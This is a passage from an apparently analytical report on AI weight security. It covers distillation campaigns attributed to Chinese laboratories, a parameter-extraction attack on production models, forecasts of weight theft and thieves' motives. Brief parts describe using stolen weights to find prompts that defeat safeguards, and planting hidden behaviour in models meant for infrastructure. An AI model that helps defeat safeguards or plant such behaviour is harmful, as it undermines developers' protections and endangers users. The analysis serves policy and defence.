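The company advised others to choose and test a model they can run on their own machines before they need it. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A closed developer could meet part of the need by giving verified security teams a version that refuses less, but those teams would still have to send stolen credentials to an outside company during an emergency.

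The example shows that open weights have a real benefit, but not how large it is. Hugging Face has its own AI engineers and hardware. One reader of its announcement asked whether a smaller organisation could do the same with a 27-billion-parameter model, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop computers were enough to run GLM-5.2. If so, many more defenders could use a model the size of GLM-5.2 than could use Kimi K3. Small hospitals and town councils, like lone attackers, lack the hardware to run the largest models.

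Tse and colleagues list other benefits that a private theft would not bring, such as independent audits, research that requires access to a model's inner workings, and versions for languages that commercial developers neglect.

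## Distillation through paid access as a third route

A developer can keep its weights secure and still lose part of what makes its model valuable, because a rival with enough paid access can collect the model's answers and use them to train its own model.

Developers routinely use distillation to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Even Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser and a leading critic of the Chinese laboratories, wrote that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model covertly, on a huge scale and against the competitor's terms.

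### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a student model trains on answers supplied by a teacher model. The copier first chooses the skills it wants to improve, such as fixing software bugs, and writes or generates thousands of tasks that require them. It gives each task to the teacher and keeps the answer. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the copier collects as much of that as it can. It then discards the bad answers, which is easiest in mathematics and programming because software can check the results.

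The student has usually learned from trillions of words of ordinary text already, so training on the teacher's answers only adjusts it. The training reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *S*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is one of *N* tasks, *yᵢ* is the teacher's answer to it, and *S* is the probability that the student would write exactly that answer. If the probability for one answer rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, that answer's contribution to the sum falls from 6.9 to 2.3. Finally, the copier tests the student on tasks it hasn't seen, looks for weak spots and gets more examples from the teacher.

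Copiers also use the teacher for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a good score. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals using Claude to generate the tasks. DeepSeek also used Claude to score the attempts. Because the student finds its own solutions, it can in principle become better than its teacher at tasks with answers that are easy to check.

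### Why the student is only an imitation

The student has its own design and weights, and it may have far fewer weights than the teacher. Very different sets of weights can produce similar answers, so the copier can't work out the teacher's weights from its answers. The copier also gets answers only to the questions it thought to ask. If the teacher refuses to help with a biological weapon, the copier has no answer to train on, whereas someone who stole the weights could train the refusal away.

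Researchers have recovered real parameters through a paid interface, but only a small part of a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step of a language model's calculation, in which it multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = *W* × internal list

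The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while *h* is only a few thousand, so the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent directions. Anyone who gathers more than *h* lists can find *h* by counting these directions and can work out *W* from them, apart from a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the answers.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The method can't recover the earlier layers, so it can't produce a working copy of a model. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the final layer has about 2.1 billion of the 405 billion parameters, or about 0.5 per cent.

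### How much of the teacher's ability carries over

After LLaMA leaked in 2023, several groups fine-tuned it on ChatGPT's answers and produced chatbots that seemed almost as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this impression in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

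On tests of knowledge and problem-solving, however, the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless their training data had covered the same kind of task. They had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, and the raters had mistaken it for ability. Adding more imitation data hardly helped, while starting from a larger model helped a good deal. Narrow imitation also worked much better than broad imitation. Training on 100,000 general ChatGPT outputs did not improve a student's score on a test of factual questions, but training only on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions raised it sharply.

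By 2025, copiers could train a student model on a reasoning model's written working, which is far more informative than the answer alone because it shows how to reach that answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek (2025) fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own model R1. The table gives results for four student models on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition.

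| Model | Parameters | Score | Share of the teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% | 100% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 91% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 87% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 70% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 36% |

DeepSeek also found that, for a small model, copying a strong teacher worked much better than learning by trial and error. It trained a 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's solutions, and that version scored 47.0 per cent, about 26 points below the distilled one.

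Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how little data this can take. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 problems, with reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $30 at just over $4 an hour for each chip. The model's score on the same competition rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, and to 56.7 per cent when the researchers made it reason for longer. Gemini scored 60.0 per cent, a lead of one problem in the 30-problem competition.

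They suggested that the student had acquired most of its ability in its original training, and that the 1,000 examples taught it to use that ability. If so, the cheap final step depended on a very expensive earlier one, which Alibaba had paid for before giving the model away. This also helps reconcile the results from 2023 and 2025. Distillation works well when the student is already strong and the examples match the task, and both conditions were more common by 2025. Competition mathematics is an easy case, though, because the answers are short and checkable. A student can't learn broad knowledge of the world from 1,000 solved problems.

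OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports a newer experiment and presents the protection of exact reasoning as a matter of cyber safety. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the company trained student models on coding and defensive security work, first by imitation and then with a little reinforcement learning. Students that saw the teacher's exact reasoning did better than those that saw only summaries. OpenAI has a commercial reason to hide its models' reasoning, but the result is consistent with the 2025 experiments, which came from groups without that motive.

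The teacher's answers are cheap compared with the cost of building a frontier model. Suppose that 16 million exchanges, roughly the total that Anthropic reported in February 2026, each produced 2,000 tokens of output at $15 per million tokens. The bill would be

16 million × 2,000 × $15 ÷ 1 million = $480,000

This estimate leaves out input tokens, and the actual cost depends on the model and the length of the exchanges. The estimate is still within the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for a criminal syndicate trying to steal weights. But the buyer also has to own or download a strong student model and pay to train it, which takes a great many chips for a student the size of Kimi K3.

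These experiments don't show how much a frontier-sized student model gains. A clean test would train the same large model twice, once with a rival's outputs and once without, but no developer has published such a test.

### The campaigns that companies and governments describe

Anthropic made the most detailed early accusation on 23 February 2026. It said three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China.

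| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, operating a computer, and understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Anthropic attributes each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence", based on account and network data and, in some cases, what other companies saw. It published totals and examples but no logs, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic also has interests at stake, since it sells access to the models and has long campaigned for the export controls that it says distillation undermines.

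MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the exchanges. DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies, but its 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth as many as the examples it used to train its own small student models. That is a modest amount of data for a frontier laboratory, though it could still be valuable, especially if Claude's grading guided a much larger round of reinforcement learning.

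Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company can therefore start distilling a new model almost as soon as it goes on sale.

OpenAI made similar complaints, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. The US government took up the issue in an April memo by Kratsios, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar.

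On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* disclosed an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operation had begun by the first week of July, and its operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption, entered a database or reached stored conversations. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

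### The American agencies' advisory

The broadest accusation came in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. In February, Anthropic had made the weaker claim that the laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on American models.

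Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period had ended and long after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the dates they give would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI itself published under a licence that lets people build on it. These slips don't refute the main charge, but they are a reason not to treat every claim in the advisory as established.

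The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. Buying that data would have added little, since 10 billion tokens at $15 per million cost $150,000. The main omissions are the research that a copier avoids by starting with answers from someone else's model, and DeepSeek's own earlier experiments, which the company had said it excluded.

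DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation. When Nature published its R1 paper in September 2025, the company said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had trained on web pages that may contain AI-written text. The company could also point to R1-Zero, a sister model that learned by reinforcement learning without any worked examples and whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. This result is good evidence that DeepSeek could produce strong reasoning by itself, but it doesn't show what went into the company's later models.

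The Chinese government rejects the charges. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", and the embassy has also said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

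### Did Moonshot distil Kimi K3?

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling the model from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. CyberScoop pointed out that he did not explain how the government knew. The agencies repeated the charge in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

Moonshot AI had already answered such rumours. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business for corporate customers, said on 21 July that K3's improvement came from original design, not from copying an existing model. He credited changes to the attention mechanism and a new training procedure that he said gets as much from 20 trillion tokens of text as training normally gets from 40 trillion.

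Another employee, Randy Xia, made the most quoted reply. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, an item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), reports Xia's argument that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and launch a frontier model in 15 days. Xia joked that this would be a Guinness world record.

The joke rebuts only a strong version of the accusation, since nobody could train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in two weeks. But a company that had nearly finished such a model could spend those two weeks collecting Fable's answers and fine-tuning on them. MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new teacher model. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models for months beforehand, and Anthropic accused it of doing so in a February report.

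Some of the scepticism came from people with no stake in Moonshot. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some to the model's technical innovations. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of Moonshot's rival OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT. The Chinese report of Huang's denial adds that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, criticised the release of K3 but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. Ball's concession deserves some weight because it went against his own side of the argument.

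The most likely account is that Moonshot built most of K3's ability itself and may have sharpened particular skills with outputs from American models. How much those outputs added is unknown. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many exchanges between the launches of Fable 5 and K3 it traces to Moonshot. Moonshot could do the same by releasing a version of K3 from before Fable 5 came out, so that others could compare it with the finished model.

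### Countermeasures

American developers responded mainly by giving copiers less to learn from. Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, that early evidence suggested the data distillers harvest had fallen by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same range as a 10- to 100-fold fall in extracted reasoning. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes one of the new measures, which stops customers from altering the earlier part of a conversation.

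When OpenAI attacked its own defences in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei. That is a large improvement, but only on one company's internal test. At the lower rate, a campaign of a million attempts would still yield 2,000 pieces of reasoning, twice as many examples as Muennighoff and colleagues needed. OpenAI would have a good chance of noticing such a campaign before it got that far.

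Both companies measured only what they can observe, so Anthropic's percentages from before and after the change exclude any campaign that went undetected. Copiers may also obtain outputs second-hand by buying other people's conversations, which Martindale describes as much harder to stop than direct attacks.

Defenses against distillation can also make the service worse for honest customers. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often shows the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. The three agencies recommend the more intrusive step of subtly altering answers when a developer suspects distillation. If the suspicion is mistaken, an ordinary customer gets worse answers without knowing it.

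The US government has made more threats than it has acted on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that it could sanction companies whose models were based on stolen technology (Quartz, 2026), and China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported a Chinese warning in response. According to Zhou, by mid-October the government had not put any of the companies on the Entity List for distillation. The list restricts what Americans may sell to the foreign organisations named on it. In November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

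The firmest step restricts access to chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule could also limit distillation, because companies that copy a model need chips to train their own on the answers they collect. DeepSeek still depended heavily on American chips for its V4 model, according to Lawfare. The company tried to train V4 on Huawei's processors, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release considerably.

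### What this means for closed weights

Distillation gives some support to the claim that keeping a model's weights private is futile. All the measures in RAND's security levels protect the weights, and none stops a customer from using the model's answers to train another. Several of the companies the agencies named, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish the weights of their leading models. An American laboratory can therefore keep its weights secure and still contribute, some months later, to a model that anyone can download.

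In the formula for marginal risk, distillation raises *C*, the harm if the weights stay secure. In the earlier illustration, *P* was 100 and *C* was 20, so publishing perfectly secure weights added 80. If a distilled model later raised *C* to 60, publishing the original would add only 40. Until the distilled model is available, though, keeping the original's weights secure still avoids the full 80.

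A distilled model may also lack the abilities people most want to contain, because a guarded interface refuses many dangerous requests. Kimi K3's hacking skills trailed the frontier by more than its general ability did, which fits this explanation, although Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. Refusals don't reliably prevent this, though. Anthropic says that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models. Z.ai also made GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in, so defenders may have benefited from distillation too.

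Whether the student inherits the teacher's safeguards depends partly on which answers the copier collects. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep those safeguards, but Gudibande and colleagues found that students trained on ChatGPT's ordinary answers picked up its tendency to avoid toxic language, so some safe behavior can carry over. A copier that wants only coding skill still has no reason to collect refusals.

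A laboratory can protect a model from distillation by keeping it internal, as Anthropic did with the model it decided not to release, though a thief could still steal the weights. A limited release, such as that of Claude Mythos Preview, gives rivals fewer chances to distill the model than a public one. Restricting access also reduces sales and the number of people who benefit, so companies can't rely on this for long with a model they need to earn money from.

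Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that distillation uses computing power much more efficiently than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or ahead of it.

The available evidence is consistent with the first half of that claim. Open-weight models trail closed ones by three to eight months, and Chinese developers describe themselves as behind. DeepSeek's technical report puts V4 three to six months behind the best models, and Moonshot says that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But capable researchers working independently with fewer chips might also be a few months behind, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much of the catching up is due to distillation.

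His claim that copiers can't catch up is reasonable for a company that relies mainly on copying, because it can't start until the teacher model is on sale and its student model usually ends up somewhat worse. But a company that uses a rival's answers to save time and then adds good reinforcement learning of its own could overtake the teacher in some subjects. Moonshot's figures already put Kimi K3 less than one point ahead of Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions.

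The new defences offer a rough test of whether distillation is what keeps Chinese models close. If it is, the gap should widen for models that finish training well after October 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had cut off most of the supply. Kimi K3.1 Pro can't be used for this test, because Moonshot announced it that same month and must have done most of the training earlier. Later models will be more informative, but the Commerce Department's chip rule took effect within weeks of the new defences, so it will be hard to tell which caused any change.

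## Forecasts and expert polls on weight theft

The formula for marginal risk depends on *q*, the chance that the weights leak to the public, and *s*, the chance that a thief takes them and keeps them private. Past incidents and leaks do not provide a figure for either chance for a closed frontier model. Forecasts of related events range from 1 to 78 per cent, but they mostly concern different events.

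The expert polls come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very fast AI progress in which China steals an American model. Dean polled people at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024 and at a smaller online session two months later. Most of the other figures come from Metaculus, where people enter probabilities and the site reports the median, and Manifold, where people bet play money and the market price serves as the probability. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists events predicted to happen within about a year, without giving probabilities.

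| Event | Deadline | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state "will most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company | Before 2030 | 27 workshop participants (Dean) | November 2024 | 78% agreed |
| Someone steals or leaks the weights of any AI system from a frontier laboratory | Before 2030 | 6 on Metaculus | December 2024 | 65% |
| The US government finds out, if a state steals frontier weights in 2027 | Within a month of the theft | 10 session participants (Dean) | January 2025 | 46.9% |
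| An authoritative source publicly blames a Russian actor for stealing a large developer's weights | Before 2030 | 3 traders on Manifold | December 2025 | 50% |
| Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack that it believes took proprietary weights | Before 2027 | 36 traders on Manifold | May 2026 | 41% |
| Someone confirms that the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident took OpenAI weights | Before 2027 | 14 on Metaculus | September 2026 | 7% |
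| An AI-led cyberattack steals a closed frontier model's complete weights | Grading in 2027 | Writers of the State of AI Report | 2026 | Predicted, no probability |
| A leak or hack makes Meta's OPT-175B public | Before 2023 | 57 on Metaculus | 2022 | 1% (it did not happen) |
| AlphaFold 3's weights leak | 31 January 2025 | 6 traders on Manifold | Winter 2024–25 | 11% |

The highest figure, 78 per cent, is the share of respondents who agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights, not an estimated probability of theft. Of the 27 respondents, 21 agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed. If "most likely" means more likely than not, the median respondent put the chance above 50 per cent, but that respondent's estimate could have been 55 or 95 per cent.

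### From theft to announcement

A company can announce a theft only if the theft has happened and somebody has noticed it. Announced thefts are therefore a subset of detected thefts, which are a subset of all thefts:

P(announced) = P(stolen) × P(detected, if stolen) × P(disclosed, if detected)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of a theft is 60 per cent, that the victim has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, and that it would disclose a detected theft 50 per cent of the time. The chance of an announcement is then

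0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 per cent

Two forecasters who agreed about everything could give answers of 60 and 15 per cent if one was estimating the chance that a theft happens and the other the chance that a theft is announced.

On the same numbers, a lack of announcements is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. The chance of a theft that nobody announces is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 per cent, and the chance of no announcement, whether or not a theft occurs, is 85 per cent. If no theft is announced, the chance that one has occurred is therefore 45 ÷ 85, or about 53 per cent, slightly below the original 60.

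Stolen weights can become public before the company notices the theft, or remain unpublished even after the company announces it. In the same example, if 10 per cent of thefts led to publication, the chance of a public leak through theft would be 6 per cent.

Deadlines further reduce the chance of an announcement in time, because disclosure can take more than a year, as it did after the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. A theft late in 2026 could easily be disclosed too late to count in a market that closes at the end of that year.

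Only one figure in the table directly estimates a step after the theft. Dean's ten participants gave a 46.9 per cent chance that, if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, the US government would find out within a month. The chance that anyone ever detects the theft should be higher, because the government might find out later or the company might notice first. Officials who found out might not tell the public, especially if doing so would reveal how they knew.

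### Are the numbers consistent?

Manifold's 41 per cent looks too high, because a theft would have to happen, be detected and be disclosed. If the chance of a theft was 60 per cent, detection and disclosure would each have to be about 83 per cent likely to give that figure. The market's terms are also narrow. They require a cyberattack, so an employee who walked out with the weights might not count, and they exclude thefts from xAI. Two automated accounts that explained their bets on Manifold put the chance at 18 and about 25 per cent.

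The market was also too small for its price to mean much. One of those accounts staked 78 units of play money on No, and that single bet moved the price from 43.3 to 39.6 per cent. The price depended heavily on who had traded last, whereas in a large market other traders would have an incentive to correct a mistaken price.

The figure for Russia is less reliable. Only three people had traded, and 50 per cent is Manifold's usual starting price, so it may not reflect anyone's considered opinion. The event must also meet many conditions. The stolen model must have taken more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, its developer must have annual revenue above $500 million, and the thief must have taken either the complete weights or a version at least 70 per cent of the way through training. A government, the victim or another authoritative source must then name a Russian actor. If this were 50 per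 cent likely, and the 65 per cent on Metaculus were also right, publicly attributed Russian thefts would account for more than three-quarters of the chance of any theft or leak, leaving little for China, criminals, insiders and unsolved thefts.

The 65 per cent figure comes from six people. It covers the theft or leak of any model from a frontier laboratory, including an old or minor one. It also combines private theft with public leaks, which the marginal-risk formula must treat separately. The figure is nearly two years old and predates the July incident and most of the security improvements that laboratories have described.

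Dean's respondents presumably knew more about security than the typical user of a forecasting site, and 90 per cent of workshop participants answered. But people who attend an AI security workshop are likely to be unusually worried about it. Seventeen of the 27 agreed that no company would successfully adopt SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. At the January session, participants gave a 51 per cent chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the project selected staff to avoid this. They gave 31.7 per cent for a Chinese project. If each researcher carries the same independent risk, the US figure implies a risk of about 1 in 280 per person.

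### Questions that nobody may be able to answer

A forecaster's reputation usually depends on forecasts that other people can check. A secret theft would probably count as no theft, so a forecaster who expects one but doubts that it will come to light has a reason to enter a low probability. Another forecaster with the same expectation may answer the question literally and enter a high one. The 65 per cent on Metaculus could combine both kinds of answer.

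The 7 per cent forecast for the Hugging Face incident avoids this ambiguity because it explicitly covers only a confirmed theft. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that OpenAI's weights were safe. If forecasters thought a theft had a 50 per cent chance of being confirmed, their forecast would imply a 14 per cent chance that the agents took weights; if they thought confirmation had a 20 per cent chance, the implied figure would be 35 per cent. Forecasters also had little evidence, since OpenAI has not said whether the incident affected its weights.

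The prediction in the State of AI Report will be hard to grade for the same reason, since the assessment in 2027 can count only known thefts. The report has graded 69 predictions since 2018 and recorded 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48 per cent were full hits. That figure isn't the probability of this theft, because the earlier predictions covered everything from chip companies to video games, and most concerned public events.

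Dean avoids part of the problem by forecasting security levels, which an authorised test could in principle check. By Dean's definition, a laboratory reaches a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights in under two months. The January participants gave a 41.5 per cent chance that Stargate (OpenAI's large data-centre project) or a cluster of similar size would reach security level 5 (SL5) before 2028.

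### What a forecast for 2030 means for one model

People who argue that theft is inevitable can cite the forecasts for 2030, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs the chance that this particular model gets out while it is still ahead of what anyone can download. Suppose the 65 per cent is right and the risk is constant over the five years from 2025 to 2029. The yearly chance of a theft or leak is then

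1 − 0.35^(1/5) ≈ 19 per cent

The risk of theft over six months, which is within the current range of the capability gap, is about 10 per cent. That figure covers every model at every frontier laboratory, so the average risk for a single model would be lower. The risk may well rise as models become more valuable. Even so, a forecast that theft is more likely than not by 2030 is compatible with most models staying secure until a comparable model is free to download.

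The forecasts also provide much more evidence about *s* than about *q*. Dean's respondents thought a state would probably steal American weights, but a state has good reasons to keep them secret. The only estimates for public leaks alone are 1 per cent for OPT-175B and 11 per cent for AlphaFold 3. Both models' developers gave the weights to approved researchers, so neither estimate is much of a guide to a closed frontier model. Nothing in the table supports the claim that such a model's weights are likely to reach everyone.

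### Larger surveys

Researchers have asked much larger groups about other risks from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The report's highlights also cover cybercrime and government restrictions on releasing models, but not weight theft, which can happen in secret and is harder to count than deaths or large financial losses.

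*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, who estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years, not how likely a theft was. Self-selection is still a problem despite the sample's size, because 20 per cent of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey.

National security specialists have discussed theft more directly, though without estimating its probability. Participants in the panels behind the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) worried that security at many laboratories was still closer to that of a university or a startup, leaving them open to "undetected compromise". This is harsher than the outside estimate, a few months later, that the leading companies were broadly at SL3, perhaps because the panels were also considering other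 laboratories. Cybersecurity Dive reported that experts in a September 2026 survey expected basic security failures to be the biggest cause of problems such as weight theft. If they are right, laboratories could prevent many thefts with ordinary measures, without matching the most capable states.

### Earlier predictions compared with events

Forecasters on Metaculus gave OPT-175B a 1 per cent chance of leaking, and they were right about that model. But LLaMA, which Meta shared in a similar way, leaked about two months after the question closed. AlphaFold 3 has had no widely known leak. A low estimate for one model can be reasonable even when the chance that at least one similar model leaks is much higher.

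By 5 December 2026, none of the four laboratories in the Manifold market had announced a theft, and with less than four weeks left, the market will probably resolve to No. That alone wouldn't show the 41 per cent estimate was wrong, since an event with a 41 per cent chance is more likely not to happen. The deadline for Aschenbrenner's prediction about algorithmic secrets has passed, but outsiders still can't check whether it came true.

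*AI 2027* puts the theft in early 2027, so it is too soon to judge that forecast. Some of Dean's supporting forecasts have been fairly accurate so far. Dean expected the leading American companies to remain at the second security level until 2026 and reach the third by December, which roughly matches outside estimates. Dean also expected China to stay about six months behind until the theft, which is well within the range that testers have measured. But Dean thought China would start merging its AI companies into a single national project around mid-2026, and Moonshot was still publishing the weights of its best model in November.

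The scenario's date rests partly on two assumptions that depart from the polls. Participants gave slightly less than even odds that the US government would discover a theft within a month, but Dean assumed that it would. They also thought SL5 before 2028 was less likely than not, but Dean assumed that the leading American project would reach it around the end of 2027. Dean justified both departures by the fast progress and heavy government involvement in the rest of the scenario.

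The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable AI progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. If everything in the scenario after April 2025 happened at that slower pace, the theft would move from early 2027 to about early 2028. This adjustment is rough because it uses progress in 2025 alone, and because a government may decide to steal a model for reasons that have little to do with the pace of AI progress.

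## Whether open near-frontier models change the incentive to spy

Spies have less reason to steal a closed model if they can download one that is nearly as good. It is harder to say whether open-weight models near the frontier reduce espionage in practice, because nobody has published data on how thieves choose their targets. The evidence is mostly reasoning about motives, plus one study of Cold War spying and a few news reports that fit more than one explanation.

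### What a thief could do with the weights

Banerjee drew up a list of motives for stealing weights in about an hour, but it is a useful starting point. A thief could run the model in private, remove its safeguards to use it for surveillance or weapons work, or sell the weights to another state. A thief could also use an unreleased model to speed up AI research, or publish the weights on principle. Weights usually reveal little about how the developer built the model, but Banerjee notes that if the developer trained it on internal documents, the thief could question it about the company's methods.

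*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of research on stealing models, adds that a copy of a model lets an attacker study its internals and prepare attacks on the original. For example, someone with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat the safeguards, then try them on the developer's live service.

Sabotage is another motive for breaking in. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that China could plant hidden behaviour in models meant for American infrastructure or defence. A saboteur has to alter the developer's own copy, not just steal one, though a single break-in might allow both theft and sabotage.

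A good free model would satisfy some of these motives much better than others.

| What the thief wants | Would a nearly equal free model do instead? |
|---|---|
| To run a capable model in private | Mostly, unless the thief needs the very best |
| To have a model without safeguards | Yes, if the free model is good at the harmful task |
| To sell access or copies | No, and it takes away customers |
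| To speed up AI research | Only if it speeds up research about as much |
| To find weaknesses in the developer's service | Only if the two models share those weaknesses |
| To sabotage the developer's model | No |
| To make closed AI free for everyone | Perhaps, if the thief cares only about access |

### Why selling a stolen model is a poor business

A thief doesn't pay to train the model but still needs computing power to run it. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the scale. A stolen model that nobody could buy elsewhere might attract customers at first. Banerjee expects the developer would then release its own best model at a lower price, although company bureaucracy might delay the release.

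Open-weight models make selling access to stolen models even less attractive. Like thieves, companies that host open-weight models don't pay to train them, but they can also advertise openly to customers who would never risk using a stolen model.

Selling whole copies to governments might bring in more. Banerjee suggests that some would pay over $100 million, but assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would be interested. That leaves few buyers, and any of them could resell or leak its copy. Buyers can also download open models for free, so they should pay no more for a copy than its advantage over those models is worth.

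A criminal might do better by demanding a ransom from the developer. The developer should be willing to pay roughly what secrecy is worth to it, so a close open-weight rival lowers the ransom too. Extortionists have a reason to publish the weights if the developer refuses, because publishing makes their next threat more believable. Lapsus$ used stolen source code in much the same way.

Some thieves would publish stolen weights for reasons other than money. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that people inside AI companies might release weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology. A good open model might satisfy some of them, but anyone who objects to companies keeping powerful models private would still want to leak the newest one. A state would normally keep a stolen model secret unless it wanted to ruin the developer's business.

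### The substitution argument

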